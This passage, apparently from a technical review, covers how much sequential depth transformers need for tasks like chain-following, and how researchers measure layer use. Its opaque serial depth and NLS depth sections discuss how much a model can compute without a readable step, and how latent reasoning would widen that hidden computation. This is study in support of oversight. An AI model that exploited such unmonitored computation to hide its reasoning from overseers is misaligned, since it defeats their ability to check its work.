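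Someone following the trail by hand has to read eight notes, one after another. A standard method in parallel computing, pointer doubling, takes three rounds. In each round, the circuit replaces every note with the note from the box it names, for all boxes at once:

| Box | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I |
| Round 1 | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | I |
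| Round 2 | E | F | G | H | I | I | I | I |
| Round 3 | I | I | I | I | I | I | I | I |

At the start, the note in A points one link ahead. After the first round it points two links ahead, then four, then eight. A chain of 1,000 links would take only ten rounds. This takes extra work, because there is no way to tell in advance which boxes the trail from A will need. The circuit updates all eight boxes in the table three times, for 24 lookups instead of eight.

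The method works because two links can merge into one before the starting point is known, like the family relations in Juan's story. Shuffles also merge, since two swaps of cups make a single rearrangement. Chess moves do too, if each one records only the square a piece leaves and the square it reaches, and special moves such as castling don't occur. A circuit can therefore track the board in a number of rounds that grows with the logarithm of n, so the claim in *Supervised Chain of Thought* that n moves require n sequential updates is too strong.

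This shortcut doesn't seem to work for some other problems, such as working out a circuit's output from a description of the circuit and its inputs. Merrill and Sabharwal explain that transformers whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length can't solve this problem in general, unless every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time also has a very fast parallel solution, which most theorists doubt. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give another example, which is planning when each action can have several possible outcomes. Two tasks with the same number of steps on paper can therefore require very different depths.

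### What transformers gain from a few more layers

Transformers can learn something close to pointer doubling. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky studied a task called k-hop induction in *Transformers, Parallel Computation, and Logarithmic Depth* (2024). In this task, a string of letters contains a hidden chain of hops, and each hop goes from a letter to the one right after its previous occurrence. For example, the string baebcabebdea ends in a. The previous a comes just before a b, so the first hop leads to that b. The previous b comes just before a c, so the second hop leads to that c.

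Sanford and colleagues proved that a transformer with ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers can solve the task for k hops, where the brackets mean rounding down. Five layers are therefore enough for eight hops, and six are enough for 16. They then trained small transformers on strings of 100 letters. Models with four layers handled up to four hops, those with five handled eight, and those with six handled 16. The attention patterns closely matched the intermediate lookups in the proof's construction, which is good evidence that the models had learned to extend the chain in parallel.

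The depth a problem requires also depends on what the architecture can do in one layer. A recurrent network reads text one token at a time and carries a summary forward. Sanford and colleagues showed that such a network needs at least k layers for k hops, unless its internal state is very large. A transformer needs fewer because attention can connect any two positions directly.

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov et al., 2024) reports a similar mechanism in small transformers trained to find paths through graphs, which are networks of nodes joined by links. For each node, the model kept track of a set of nodes reachable from it, and each layer extended these sets, so the number of nodes covered could grow exponentially with the number of layers. But the models had more trouble learning the task on larger graphs, and adding parameters didn't solve this, so a model with enough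 layers may still fail to learn the algorithm. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (Musat, 2024) describes a retrieval task for which the minimum number of layers a transformer needs grows with the logarithm of the input size.

Merrill and Sabharwal proved a more general result about models that repeat a block of layers more times for longer inputs, with the number of repetitions growing as log₂ n for an input of length n. These models can do two things that fixed-depth transformers probably can't.

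The first is recognising regular languages, which are patterns that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can check by reading one symbol at a time. Tracking five cups through a series of shuffles is a problem of this type. A model without loops needs 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers for n symbols, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. By this formula, 29 layers are enough for 64 symbols, but 65 symbols need 33, one more than many small language models have.

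The other is graph connectivity, the problem of deciding whether a path leads from one node to another. The method extends pointer doubling. It first finds all pairs of nodes at most one link apart, then all pairs at most two links apart, then four, and so on, each time by checking every possible node in the middle. This takes 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers for n nodes, so 32 layers are enough for 128 nodes and 80 layers for about 2.1 billion.

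Merrill and Sabharwal call the limit at 80 layers practically unbounded, but the construction also needs n³ blank tokens as working space, or about two million tokens for 128 nodes and about 10²⁸ for 2.1 billion. Some of its attention heads must also use later tokens, which GPT-style models can't do. The theorem gives a depth that is enough in principle, but a real model could run out of working space on graphs much smaller than its depth would allow.

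The formula for regular languages fits trained models better. Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers with 6 to 24 layers to track shuffles of five objects, and recorded the longest sequence on which the best model of each depth stayed at least 95% accurate. The results closely fitted this line:

layers = 4.8 · log₂ n − 15.8

Doubling the length of the sequence therefore took about five more layers, compared with four in the theoretical construction. Width helped much less. In six-layer models, doubling the width added only about seven symbols to the length they could handle.

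### Conjectures behind the lower bounds

All these constructions show that a certain depth is enough. Showing that a problem can't be solved with less is much harder, and those results depend on unproved conjectures.

The conjecture for regular languages is that fixed-depth threshold circuits can't solve every problem that circuits with two-input gates can solve in logarithmic depth. Tracking shuffles of five objects is among the hardest problems in that larger class, so a fixed-depth solution to it would give a fixed-depth solution to all of them. Similarly, graph connectivity is among the hardest problems that a machine can solve with very little memory if it may guess and then check its guesses, so a fixed-depth solution to it would extend to all of those problems.

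The lower bound for k-hop induction rests on a conjecture about networks of many computers that exchange messages in rounds, where each computer has far too little memory for the whole input. According to the conjecture, the number of rounds such a network needs to determine whether n nodes form one ring or two rings of half the size grows at least with the logarithm of n. Sanford and colleagues proved that the network can simulate a transformer using a fixed number of rounds per layer. A transformer of moderate width that solved k-hop induction with much less depth than the bound would therefore let the computers distinguish the two cases in fewer rounds than the conjecture allows.

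Theorists have good reasons for these conjectures but are far from proving them. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (June 2026) describes strong lower bounds against TC0 as a central open problem, and notes that strong bounds have not been proved even for circuits with three layers of threshold gates. For most problems, then, the "depth required" in a rating would be the depth of the best known method, and a better method could lower it.

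### What written reasoning adds

A model runs a forward pass for each token it writes, so a model with 32 layers that writes 100 tokens can run up to 3,200 layers in sequence, as long as the tokens carry the intermediate results that later passes need.

Sanford and colleagues calculated that a single-layer transformer must write at least k tokens to take k hops in their task, unless it is very wide. It would therefore need at least 1,000 tokens for 1,000 hops, while a model that doubles its reach at each layer would need 11 layers and no written reasoning.

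Short chains of thought may add less than expected. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a fixed-depth transformer can still solve only problems in TC0 if the number of tokens it writes grows logarithmically with input length. Repeating its layers a logarithmic number of times instead is enough to solve graph connectivity. Each repetition passes on the full residual stream at every position, which carries more information than the single vocabulary choice passed on by a written token.

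*Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) proves a closely related result by counting. If a model writes log₂ n binary symbols, it can produce only n different transcripts. A circuit can check all n in parallel, keep the one in which every symbol matches what the model would have written, and read off the answer. This adds at most two steps to the circuit's depth for any number of symbols up to log₂ n.

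The argument is much less practical with a realistic vocabulary. A model with 65,536 possible tokens could produce n¹⁶ transcripts, which is still polynomial but comes to 10⁴⁸ for an input of 1,000 tokens. So the theorem has little bearing on whether writing ten words helps a real model. The proof also doesn't apply to longer chains, which are much more powerful. Sanford and colleagues cite earlier proofs that transformers can simulate any ordinary computer program if the chain of thought can grow polynomially with the program's running time.

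### Opaque serial depth

Safety researchers want to know how much a model can work out before it has to write something down. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this with opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation that doesn't pass through a human-readable step. For an ordinary language model, that computation is a single forward pass.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure depth as circuit depth, which depends only on the function a network computes and not on how its designers divided it up. Each gate in the circuit may add or multiply two numbers, take the larger or smaller of them, or apply a function to a single number. They don't count layers, the more obvious measure, because they say nobody has defined exactly what a layer is. For example, a normalisation step could count as a layer or as part of one, and attention arguably does more than a simple weighted sum.

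Finding the shallowest possible circuit for a large network is probably hopeless. But the network's own operations form a circuit, so its depth is an upper bound on the minimum depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has one input, two hidden layers of four units each and one output. Each hidden unit ends with a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero.

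| Part of the network | Operations on the longest path | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | multiply, ReLU | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | multiply, add, add, ReLU | 4 |
| Output | multiply, add, add | 3 |
| Total | | 9 |

Adding four numbers takes two rounds because a gate can add only two at a time. The circuit first adds them in pairs, then adds the two results. As with pointer doubling, the number of rounds grows slowly, so adding 1,024 numbers takes only ten. Extra width therefore adds little depth, whereas depth grows in proportion to the number of layers.

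The same method gives much larger numbers for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. T is the length of the text in tokens, and the totals are for the longest text each model accepts.

| Model | Formula | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 · log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 · log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 · log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 · log₂ T | 11,662 |

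The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. Text length has little effect on depth, since doubling the text adds only 20 steps in the largest model.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues did these calculations by hand, which can take hours for a new architecture. They also wrote a program that takes seconds, but its results are 27% to 29% higher because it misses some ways to combine operations. For the 1B model, it gives 5,728 instead of 4,490. Two models can therefore be compared fairly only if someone has looked equally hard for ways to combine operations in both.

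They also tried the program on a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many parallel feedforward networks. It had 28 layers and used about 11 billion parameters per token, a number similar to Gemma 3 12B's, but its depth was only 4,096 compared with Gemma's 11,268. Models that do a similar amount of computation per token can thus differ greatly in how much of it happens in sequence.

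### NLS depth

The result also depends on which steps count as readable. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published its own version of the measure in September 2026, and Sheffield and colleagues later described it in a paper. They call it NLS depth, short for "Natural-Language-rooted node"-Separated depth.

A token counts as readable under this definition if the model originally learned to produce it by imitating text or other material that people can understand. Developers must not have added new symbols without a human meaning, or trained the model to use ordinary words as a code for its internal states. The NLS depth stays the same even if the chain of thought turns into gibberish during ordinary training. This makes the figure easy to calculate in advance, but a low figure doesn't guarantee that anyone can follow the model's reasoning.

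For a standard transformer, Sheffield and colleagues give an approximate formula:

NLS depth ≈ L · (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

L is the number of layers, d is the width of the residual stream, and S is the length of the text. Most of the depth comes from long sums. In each layer, four run over roughly d numbers and one runs over all S positions. The 17 includes 7 rounds for comparing two positions inside an attention head, 2 because the feedforward network is usually four times as wide as the residual stream, and 8 for the remaining operations.

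Take a model with 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and a text of 131,072 tokens. The logarithms are 12 and 17, so the calculation is:

32 · (4 · 12 + 17 + 17) = 32 · 82 = 2,624

Doubling the text length raises this to 2,656 and doubling the width raises it to 2,752, but doubling the number of layers doubles it to 5,248. Unsurprisingly, Sheffield and colleagues found that NLS depth correlates strongly with the number of layers across open models.

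These figures are not comparable with those of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, because the two papers allow different gates. In NLS depth, a gate can compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, and the model's weights count as fixed parts of the gates, so a multiplication, an addition and a ReLU can merge into one step. The small network with a depth of 9 has only one input and one output, so a single gate could replace it, giving an NLS depth of 1. For Gemma 3 1B, Sheffield and colleagues get 1,954, less than half the 4,490 that Brown-Cohen and colleagues get for the same model.

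No open model that reasons in ordinary text has an NLS depth above about 17,000. Sheffield and colleagues don't know the figures for closed models, but would be surprised if any had more than twice that. Depth has grown slowly, roughly as the fourth root of the number of parameters a model uses per token, so doubling the depth takes about 16 times as many of these parameters. If training budgets keep growing at their historical rate, the researchers expect depth to double every three to four years.

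A change of architecture could raise the figure much faster. If the 32-layer model ran its whole stack four times for each token, its NLS depth would rise from 2,624 to about 10,500. Even running the stack twice would add as much depth as several years of ordinary growth, which is one reason the reports about OpenAI's Astra attracted so much attention. Latent reasoning would raise it much more. In Meta's COCONUT design, for example, the model feeds its final internal state back into its first layer instead of writing a token. After 1,000 such steps, the 32-layer model would have a depth of about 2.6 million.

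The measure can also give a high figure for computation that hardly matters. Sheffield and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model with 61 layers, was much deeper than similar models by this measure, mainly because of a routine that repeatedly rescales a small table of numbers. The routine runs twice in every layer and adds about 100 steps each time, for a total of 12,200. But each run works on only 16 numbers and uses no learned parameters, so it can't be doing any hidden planning. The researchers call this a flaw in their definition.

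They think developers could justify leaving such routines out, and that the error is small compared with the effect of latent reasoning. Both points seem reasonable, but the first requires someone to judge which steps are worth counting. The case of Kimi-K3, another open model, is less clear. Its high figure comes from a different kind of attention, and the researchers find this depth somewhat concerning, though probably less so than the same depth from ordinary layers.

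### What these figures can rank

Opaque serial depth and NLS depth rate architectures, so they can't rank tasks. The 32-layer model has 2,624 steps available at its full text length, whatever the question. Recalculating the figure for each question's actual length would give 2,208 steps for 16 tokens and 2,272 for 40, but this difference depends only on the number of tokens, not on the content of the text.

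Required depth can rank families of problems whose inputs grow, but not individual problems. Threshold circuits can multiply numbers of any length in a fixed depth. Following a chain takes a depth that grows with the logarithm of its length, and evaluating a circuit probably takes a depth that grows faster than any power of the logarithm of the circuit's size. Benchmark designers can use this ranking to identify which kinds of question a model that answers in a single pass should eventually fail, but not the length at which it will fail. Growth rates ignore constant factors, so a method that takes 3 · log₂ n steps and one that takes 300 · log₂ n steps belong to the same class.

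Required depth is meaningful only for a set of questions, not for a single one. A circuit that ignores its input and always outputs "grandson" answers Juan's story correctly with no depth, and it is small enough to meet the size limit. The story also belongs to many sets. The required depth grows with the logarithm of the number of relations if the set includes family stories of every length, but it is constant if the set includes only stories with exactly five relations. The person building the benchmark has to choose the set, and the rating depends on that choice.

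Even with the family settled, the scale is coarse. Suppose a benchmark contains chains of two to ten relations and rates each by the number of rounds needed to merge them all:

| Relations in the chain | Merging in parallel | Merging one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 to 4 | 2 | 2 to 3 |
| 5 to 8 | 3 | 4 to 7 |
| 9 to 10 | 4 | 8 to 9 |

Measured by required depth, a chain of five relations is as hard as a chain of eight, because merging neighboring pairs in parallel takes three rounds for either. A model that merges relations one at a time would need four rounds for the chain of five and seven for the chain of eight. Complexity theory can't predict which method a trained model uses, or whether it follows the chain at all.

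## Layer use on standard benchmarks

Only measurement can settle whether a trained model uses more depth on harder questions. Researchers first measured this on existing benchmarks because many already sort their questions by difficulty. In the two main studies, the models used about the same depth on easy and hard questions.

### The two halves of a network

Csordás and colleagues worked mostly with Llama 3.1 70B and repeated the main tests on other Llama and Qwen models. Their layer-skipping experiments suggested that layers in the second half of the network refine the current prediction and produce little that later tokens use. Two simpler measurements also support this.

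One measure of layer use is the size of each layer's contribution relative to the residual stream. In Llama 3.1 70B, it held fairly steady through the first half of the model, dropped sharply around the middle and rose again only in the last few layers. Some decline is normal because the residual stream grows as layers add to it, but this growth would explain a gradual decline better than a sudden drop.

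The other measurement is the cosine similarity between a layer's contribution and the residual stream, which is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if perpendicular and −1 if opposite. Csordás and colleagues interpret a positive value to mean that the layer strengthens what is already there, a negative value to mean that it erases it, and a value near zero to mean that it writes something new. After a few early layers, the values were mostly negative until the middle of the network, where they turned positive. The method can miss new content if a layer both erases one thing and writes another.

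The layer where this change happens is an estimate of the model's effective depth, the number of layers that appear to compute new content before the rest mostly refine the prediction. In Llama 3.1 70B, that is about half of the layers.

Yet when Csordás and colleagues compared 132 open models, they found that deeper models scored higher on benchmarks, even after accounting for other factors related to scale. To find out what the extra layers do, they compared Qwen 2.5 1.5B (28 layers) with Qwen 2.5 14B (48 layers). For every pair of layers, they trained a linear map to predict the larger model's residual stream from the smaller one's. If the larger model used its extra layers for new kinds of computation, some of its layers should have been hard to predict from any layer of the smaller model.

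Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so layer 14 of the small model corresponds roughly to layer 24 of the large one. The large model seems to do much the same computation in smaller steps. If this holds beyond one pair of models from one family, a depth rating could be expressed as a fraction of the network's total layers and compared across models.

### Comparing easy and hard questions

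Csordás and colleagues also condensed their layer-skipping results into a depth score:

depth score = Σ (l · e_l) / Σ e_l

Here l is the layer number, and e_l measures how much skipping that layer for earlier tokens changes the computation at later tokens. If a three-layer model has effects of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, its score is 1.5. If the effects are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the later layers matter more and the score rises to 2.3.

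MATH contains mathematics problems with difficulty levels from 1 to 5, and MQuAKE contains questions that require a known number of hops between facts. In samples of 20 random examples for each level or number of hops, the score did not increase with difficulty level on MATH or with the number of hops on MQuAKE.

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended this work to Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They defined effective depth in three ways:

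- the layer where the average cosine similarity changes from negative to positive
- the layer where the logit lens distribution gets close to the final one, meaning that the KL divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, falls below half its highest value
- the first layer where the logit lens's top five tokens overlap with the final top five by more than 30%

They applied these definitions to three benchmarks. HellaSwag asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday description, GSM8K contains grade-school word problems, and AIME 2024 contains competition problems. The 32B base model, which has 64 layers, gave these results:

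| Definition | HellaSwag | GSM8K | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 43 | 46 | 46 |
| KL divergence | 60 | 57 | 59 |
| Top-five overlap | 61 | 59 | 60 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't adapt its depth to the difficulty of the task. Effective depth varies much more between models than between benchmarks, because it grows with the number of layers and stays at a fairly similar fraction of the total.

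They also tested versions of the same Qwen models that were trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to write long chains of thought. The 32B version had cosine depths of 42, 42 and 46, so it used no more depth per token than the base model. The researchers attribute its better reasoning to the length of its text instead.

In *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning*, Meng, Xie and Chen (2026) found a difference where Hu and colleagues did not. They measured the entropy of the logit lens distribution, which is high when the probability is spread over many tokens. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the entropy fell below 2.5 nats (a unit of entropy) by layer 10. In a version trained further with reinforcement learning, it stayed above 5 nats until somewhere between layers 15 and 20. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the models learned to reason in different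 ways and the researchers used different measures. Additional training might also change how well the logit lens fits the early layers, which could raise the entropy without any extra computation.

### How much the null result shows

The three benchmarks differ in much more than difficulty. HellaSwag is about everyday events, while the other two require calculation. By the cosine measure, AIME had a greater depth than HellaSwag in seven of the 12 models that Hu and colleagues tested and the same depth in the other five, so difficulty might have a small effect after all.

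Comparing GSM8K with AIME is fairer, because both consist of mathematics problems and AIME is far harder. AIME had greater depth than GSM8K in three models, less in four and the same in five. The small differences in depth therefore seem to reflect whether a benchmark contains everyday text or mathematics, rather than how hard its questions are.

Other experiments also suggest that layer use depends on the type of task. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) removed layers from models and found that accuracy on GSM8K depended strongly on middle and deep layers, whereas accuracy on knowledge tests depended more on shallow ones. Which layers looked important also varied with the scoring method. A benchmark could therefore appear to need deep layers because of its subject or scoring format.

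Another problem is that different definitions of effective depth give conflicting results. For the 32B base model, HellaSwag is the shallowest benchmark by cosine similarity but the deepest by both logit lens measures. Effective depth varies by up to 18 layers depending on the definition, but by at most three depending on the benchmark.

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable, especially the two based on the logit lens. For the 1.5B model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, the KL measure gives a depth of 20 on HellaSwag, 1 on GSM8K and 24 on AIME. The overlap measure gives 23, 23 and 24, so the model is unlikely to have finished its computation on GSM8K at layer 1. The KL measure may be wrong here because it uses the highest divergence at any layer as its reference, so an unusually high value at the start would make the next layer look settled. Errors like this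 could easily hide a real shift of two or three layers.

The depth score has a different weakness. It counts only a layer's effects on later tokens, so it leaves out work the model does at the position just before the answer. If a model completes the last hop there, a four-hop question could use more layers than a two-hop question without raising the score. The token-erasing test doesn't have this limitation, but Csordás and colleagues applied it only to individual examples.

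Both studies have a more basic problem with written solutions, because a harder mathematics problem may need more steps, each about as difficult as a step in an easier problem. A model that used only as much depth as each token required would then have about the same average depth on both problems. The null result is still evidence about a model's behaviour over a whole solution, but it is weak evidence about questions that a model has to answer in a single pass. This is one reason Curth and colleagues returned to the question with family stories that require a one-word answer.

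The result may also depend on training. Csordás and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on mathematics problems and examined four examples. In all these models, later steps of a calculation used deeper layers. The effect was strongest in a model that shared parameters between layers, particularly when it learned to predict only the answers. When they fine-tuned an existing Llama model on the task instead, most examples showed no such pattern. Transformers can therefore learn to use more depth for longer calculations, but ordinary language model training may not teach them to.

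### Counting the tokens that settle late

Averages can hide a few difficult tokens among many easy ones. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) therefore looked at each token separately in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*. In one solution by GPT-OSS-120B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, words such as "and" and "is" often settled in fairly early layers. Tokens after a plus or equals sign, and the answer itself, settled much later.

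They used the logit lens to get a distribution p_l at each layer and compared it with the final distribution p_L using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD = H((p_L + p_l) / 2) − ½ H(p_L) − ½ H(p_l)

H is entropy. With entropy in bits, the divergence is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no tokens in common. A token settles at the first layer where the divergence is 0.5 or less. If that layer is at least 85% of the way through the network, it counts as a deep-thinking token. In a model with 36 layers, this means layer 31 or later. The deep-thinking ratio is the share of such tokens in a response:

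deep-thinking ratio = number of deep-thinking tokens / total number of tokens

The threshold of 0.5 is quite generous. Suppose the final layer gives "grandson" a probability of 100%, while an earlier layer gives "grandson" 30% and "son" 70%. The divergence is then about 0.49, so the token counts as settled even though the earlier layer gives the wrong word a higher probability. The token still counts as settled if a later layer moves further away from the final answer. The definition of the settling layer used for Elizabeth's and Juan's stories is stricter, because the top token must not change in any later layer.

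Chen and colleagues tested eight model variants on two mathematics competitions, AIME (two years) and HMMT, and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. They sampled 25 responses to each question, sorted the responses into five equal groups by deep-thinking ratio, and correlated the ratio with accuracy across the groups. The correlation averaged 0.687 and was negative in only two of the 32 combinations of model and benchmark.

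Answer length had an average correlation of −0.594 with accuracy, so longer responses tended to be wrong more often. The correlation for shortness is therefore +0.594, not far below that of the deep-thinking ratio, and in 12 of the 32 combinations shortness correlated with accuracy more strongly than the ratio did. The best measure of the model's confidence had an average correlation of 0.605.

These correlations look stronger than they are because they rest on five group averages, which remove most of the variation between individual responses. Meng and colleagues show how large this effect can be. They used a similar measure, the average layer at which the entropy falls below a threshold. On 8,000 attempts at MATH problems, accuracy rose from 17% in the group with the lowest depth to 41% in the group with the highest. But the rank correlation for individual attempts was only about 0.15,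 and a randomly chosen correct attempt had a greater depth than a randomly chosen incorrect one about 60% of the time (chance would be 50%).

### Difficult questions or good attempts?

Chen and colleagues found that answers are more often correct when the deep-thinking ratio is higher. If the ratio measured difficulty, it should be higher on questions that models get wrong, so it seems to measure the quality of an attempt instead.

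Their method for choosing between responses supports this interpretation. They sampled 48 responses to each question, kept the half with the highest ratios, and took a majority vote. On AIME 2025, this raised the accuracy of GPT-OSS-120B from 92.7% with all 48 votes to 94.7%, with about half the compute. All 48 responses answered the same question, so differences in difficulty can't explain why some were more useful than others. The gain is small, though, and on GPQA-Diamond, choosing by confidence worked slightly better.

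It is less clear which quality of an attempt the ratio captures. Calculating the ratio from only the first 50 tokens of each response worked about as well as using the whole response. The model has probably not done much of its reasoning by that point, so the ratio might reflect, for example, how directly a response starts on the problem rather than how deeply the model reasons about it.

Length also affects the ratio. In one example, a wrong response to an AIME problem had 27,724 tokens and a ratio of 13.9%, while a correct one had 3,725 tokens and a ratio of 19.0%. The wrong response had a lower ratio but more deep-thinking tokens, about 3,850 compared with 710. Comparing responses of the same length would be a stronger test.

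The same problem appears when GPT-OSS-120B is instructed to reason more. Its accuracy rises, but its deep-thinking ratio falls. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model spreads its computation over more tokens, each of which needs less revision in late layers. They caution that the ratio may not be comparable between models, or even between settings of one model, which would be a serious problem for a benchmark rating.

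*Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) found that solution length distorts other internal measurements too. It tracked the path of a model's internal states as the model wrote a solution, and greater length by itself changed the path's shape. The path still varied with difficulty in programming, mathematics and logic problems after the paper corrected for length. Difficulty therefore seems to affect the model's internal states, but the path's shape across tokens does not measure the number of sequential steps within a forward pass.

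The deep-thinking ratio also depends on how researchers measure the distance between layers. On AIME 2025, its correlation with accuracy was 0.869 with Jensen–Shannon divergence and −0.698 with KL divergence. On HMMT, using cosine similarity of the internal states reduced the correlation from 0.895 to 0.172. Chen and colleagues think KL divergence is unreliable here because early distributions are so flat. They may be right, but a measure of reasoning depth should not depend this much on a technical choice.

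Yauw, Kou and Yang (2026), in *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning*, tested three other reasoning models with a stricter version of the method, which required the divergence to stay below the threshold in all later layers. They object that the method marks too many tokens to be informative and does not distinguish deep computation from relevance to the answer. To find relevant tokens, they looked for points where the model's final internal state was unusually closely related to the correct answer. Where they could make the comparison, between 63% and 94% of these tokens were also deep-thinking tokens. But in a typical response, at most about 10% of the deep-thinking tokens were relevant by this measure, so most had no obvious connection to the answer.

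### Information gained per step

Another approach measures how much new information a model computes at each token, regardless of depth. In *Measuring In-Context Computation Complexity via Hidden State Prediction*, Herrmann, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2025) inserted a layer into a language model to compress each internal state into a code. A small predictor then estimates the next code from the previous ones. The measure, called PHi loss, is the KL divergence between the predicted and actual codes. It is high when the model has computed something that was not obvious from its earlier states.

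PHi loss separates difficulty from unpredictability. In Llama 3.2 3B, it was low both for software licences the model had memorised and for randomly shuffled words, which are unpredictable but contain nothing to work out. It was higher for unfamiliar books and computer code.

The relationship was much weaker for mathematics. On MATH, the correlation between PHi loss and difficulty level was 0.079 after controlling for how well the model predicted the text. This correlation is statistically reliable but corresponds to less than 1% of the variation in difficulty. PHi loss also tended to be higher for correct solutions than for incorrect ones, so it has the same ambiguity as the deep-thinking ratio.

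The method also has practical problems. Placing the extra layer too early damaged the model's predictions, and the clearest results came from placing it after layers 18 to 24. Copying a random sequence, which requires memory but very little reasoning, also increased the loss because the model had to pass the whole sequence through the compressed code to repeat it later.

A follow-up paper, *Multiple Token Divergence* (Herrmann, Alcaide and colleagues, 2025), describes PHi loss as invasive and potentially unstable. It proposes a simpler method that compares the full model's prediction with that of a small additional module, which receives the latest token but not the full model's current computation. If the two predictions are nearly the same, the full model probably didn't need its many layers for that token. This comes closer to measuring depth, but a large difference could also mean that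 the module is too small to detect some simple pattern.

On the worked solutions in MATH, the new measure had a correlation of 0.179 with difficulty in MiMo-7B, an open model from Xiaomi. This is higher than the correlation for PHi loss, though the researchers tested the two measures on different models. Correct solutions tended to have lower values, the opposite of the earlier result. In pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution, the one with the lower value was correct 67.1% of the time. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that some models oversimplify their reasoning and others overcomplicate it, so extra computation could be a sign of a correct solution in one model and an incorrect one in another. Results for Mistral 7B were similar, so it is unclear whether the reversal comes from the models or from the new measure.

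The average probability that the model assigned to each token takes much less computation to measure, and it did better on both tasks. Choosing the solution with the higher average was right 73.3% of the time. On the worked solutions, the average also correlated more strongly with difficulty (0.249 compared with 0.179), although the model assigned higher probabilities to the solutions to harder problems. The new measure correlated more strongly with difficulty only on solutions that the model wrote itself (0.199 compared with 0.158).

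## Experiments that vary the number of relations

Juan's story contains five relations, but a reader never has to think about all five at once. The reader can combine two, remember the result and go on to the next. Other problems can't be split up like this, because the effect of each part depends on the others. Relational complexity measures this kind of difficulty, and it can be high in a problem with very few steps.

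### Variables in a single step

Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998), in *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity*, proposed that human reasoning is limited by the number of variables a person can relate at once, not the number of items they can remember. In one of their examples, choosing a restaurant, there are two variables if the choice depends only on money: the amount of money and the restaurant. If people also spend more on important occasions, but mainly when they have plenty of money, the effect of the occasion depends on the money, so there are three variables to consider together. If hunger also makes people spend more, but only when they aren't really poor, there are four.

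A task's relational complexity is the number of variables in its most demanding step, assuming the person uses the least demanding method available. Extra steps don't raise it. Counting the peas in a box, for example, takes a long time, but no single step is hard.

By this measure, Elizabeth's story and Juan's are equally complex. Each step combines two known relations into a new one, as when "son" and "son" make "grandson", so it involves three variables. Juan's story has more steps, but none is more demanding.

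Suppose one jug contains 3 spoons of syrup in 5 cups of water, and another contains 4 spoons in 7 cups. The first is slightly sweeter, but changing any one of the four numbers by 1 can reverse the answer. Halford and colleagues count a proportion as a relation between four variables, and think this is why children find proportions difficult. A circuit that can multiply and compare numbers needs only two rounds, one to multiply 3 by 7 and 4 by 5 at the same time, and one to compare 21 with 20.

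| Problem | Steps, one at a time | Rounds, in parallel | Variables in the hardest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth's story | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Juan's story | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| A chain of ten relations | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| The two jugs | 3 | 2 | 4 |

The jug task has higher relational complexity than the chain of ten relations but requires less depth, so a rating that tracks one property may not track the other.

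The value of 4 for the jugs applies to someone who compares all four numbers directly. An adult can instead divide 3 by 5, remember 0.6, do the same for the other jug and compare the two results. Halford and colleagues call it segmentation when people break a task into steps, and chunking when they treat several variables as one. Chunking hides how those variables are related. A driver who reads a speed off a dial handles only one variable, but can't tell from the dial how the speed would change if the same trip took longer. Relational complexity thus depends on the person's method, much as the depth a model uses depends on the model's method. *Planning Following Stroke* points out that estimating relational complexity requires good knowledge of how people actually do the task.

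We can test whether a relation needs all its variables by splitting it into smaller relations and recombining them. Suppose John played tennis at the school and soccer at the park, and Mark played soccer at the park. One list can record who played which game, and another where each game took place. Combining the lists gives exactly the original three facts, so the complexity is two. If Mark also played soccer at the school, the same procedure wrongly adds that John played soccer there. Person, game and place then have to stay together, so the complexity is three.

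*Higher Structures in Deep Learning* illustrates the same distinction with rings. Three rings can form a closed chain in which every pair interlocks, and a list of the pairs fully describes the arrangement. In a Borromean link, no two rings interlock, yet the three can't be pulled apart.

*Higher Structures in Deep Learning* (2026) calls the chain reducible and the Borromean link irreducible. Relational complexity counts only what is left after every possible reduction.

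### How many variables people can relate

Halford and colleagues estimated that adults can relate about four variables at once, though they describe this as a soft limit. Part of their evidence came from asking 30 academics and graduate students about statistical interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on the others. The most common answer, given by 14 people, was that they could confidently interpret interactions between at most three factors, which makes four variables when the outcome is included. Ten said two factors and six said four.

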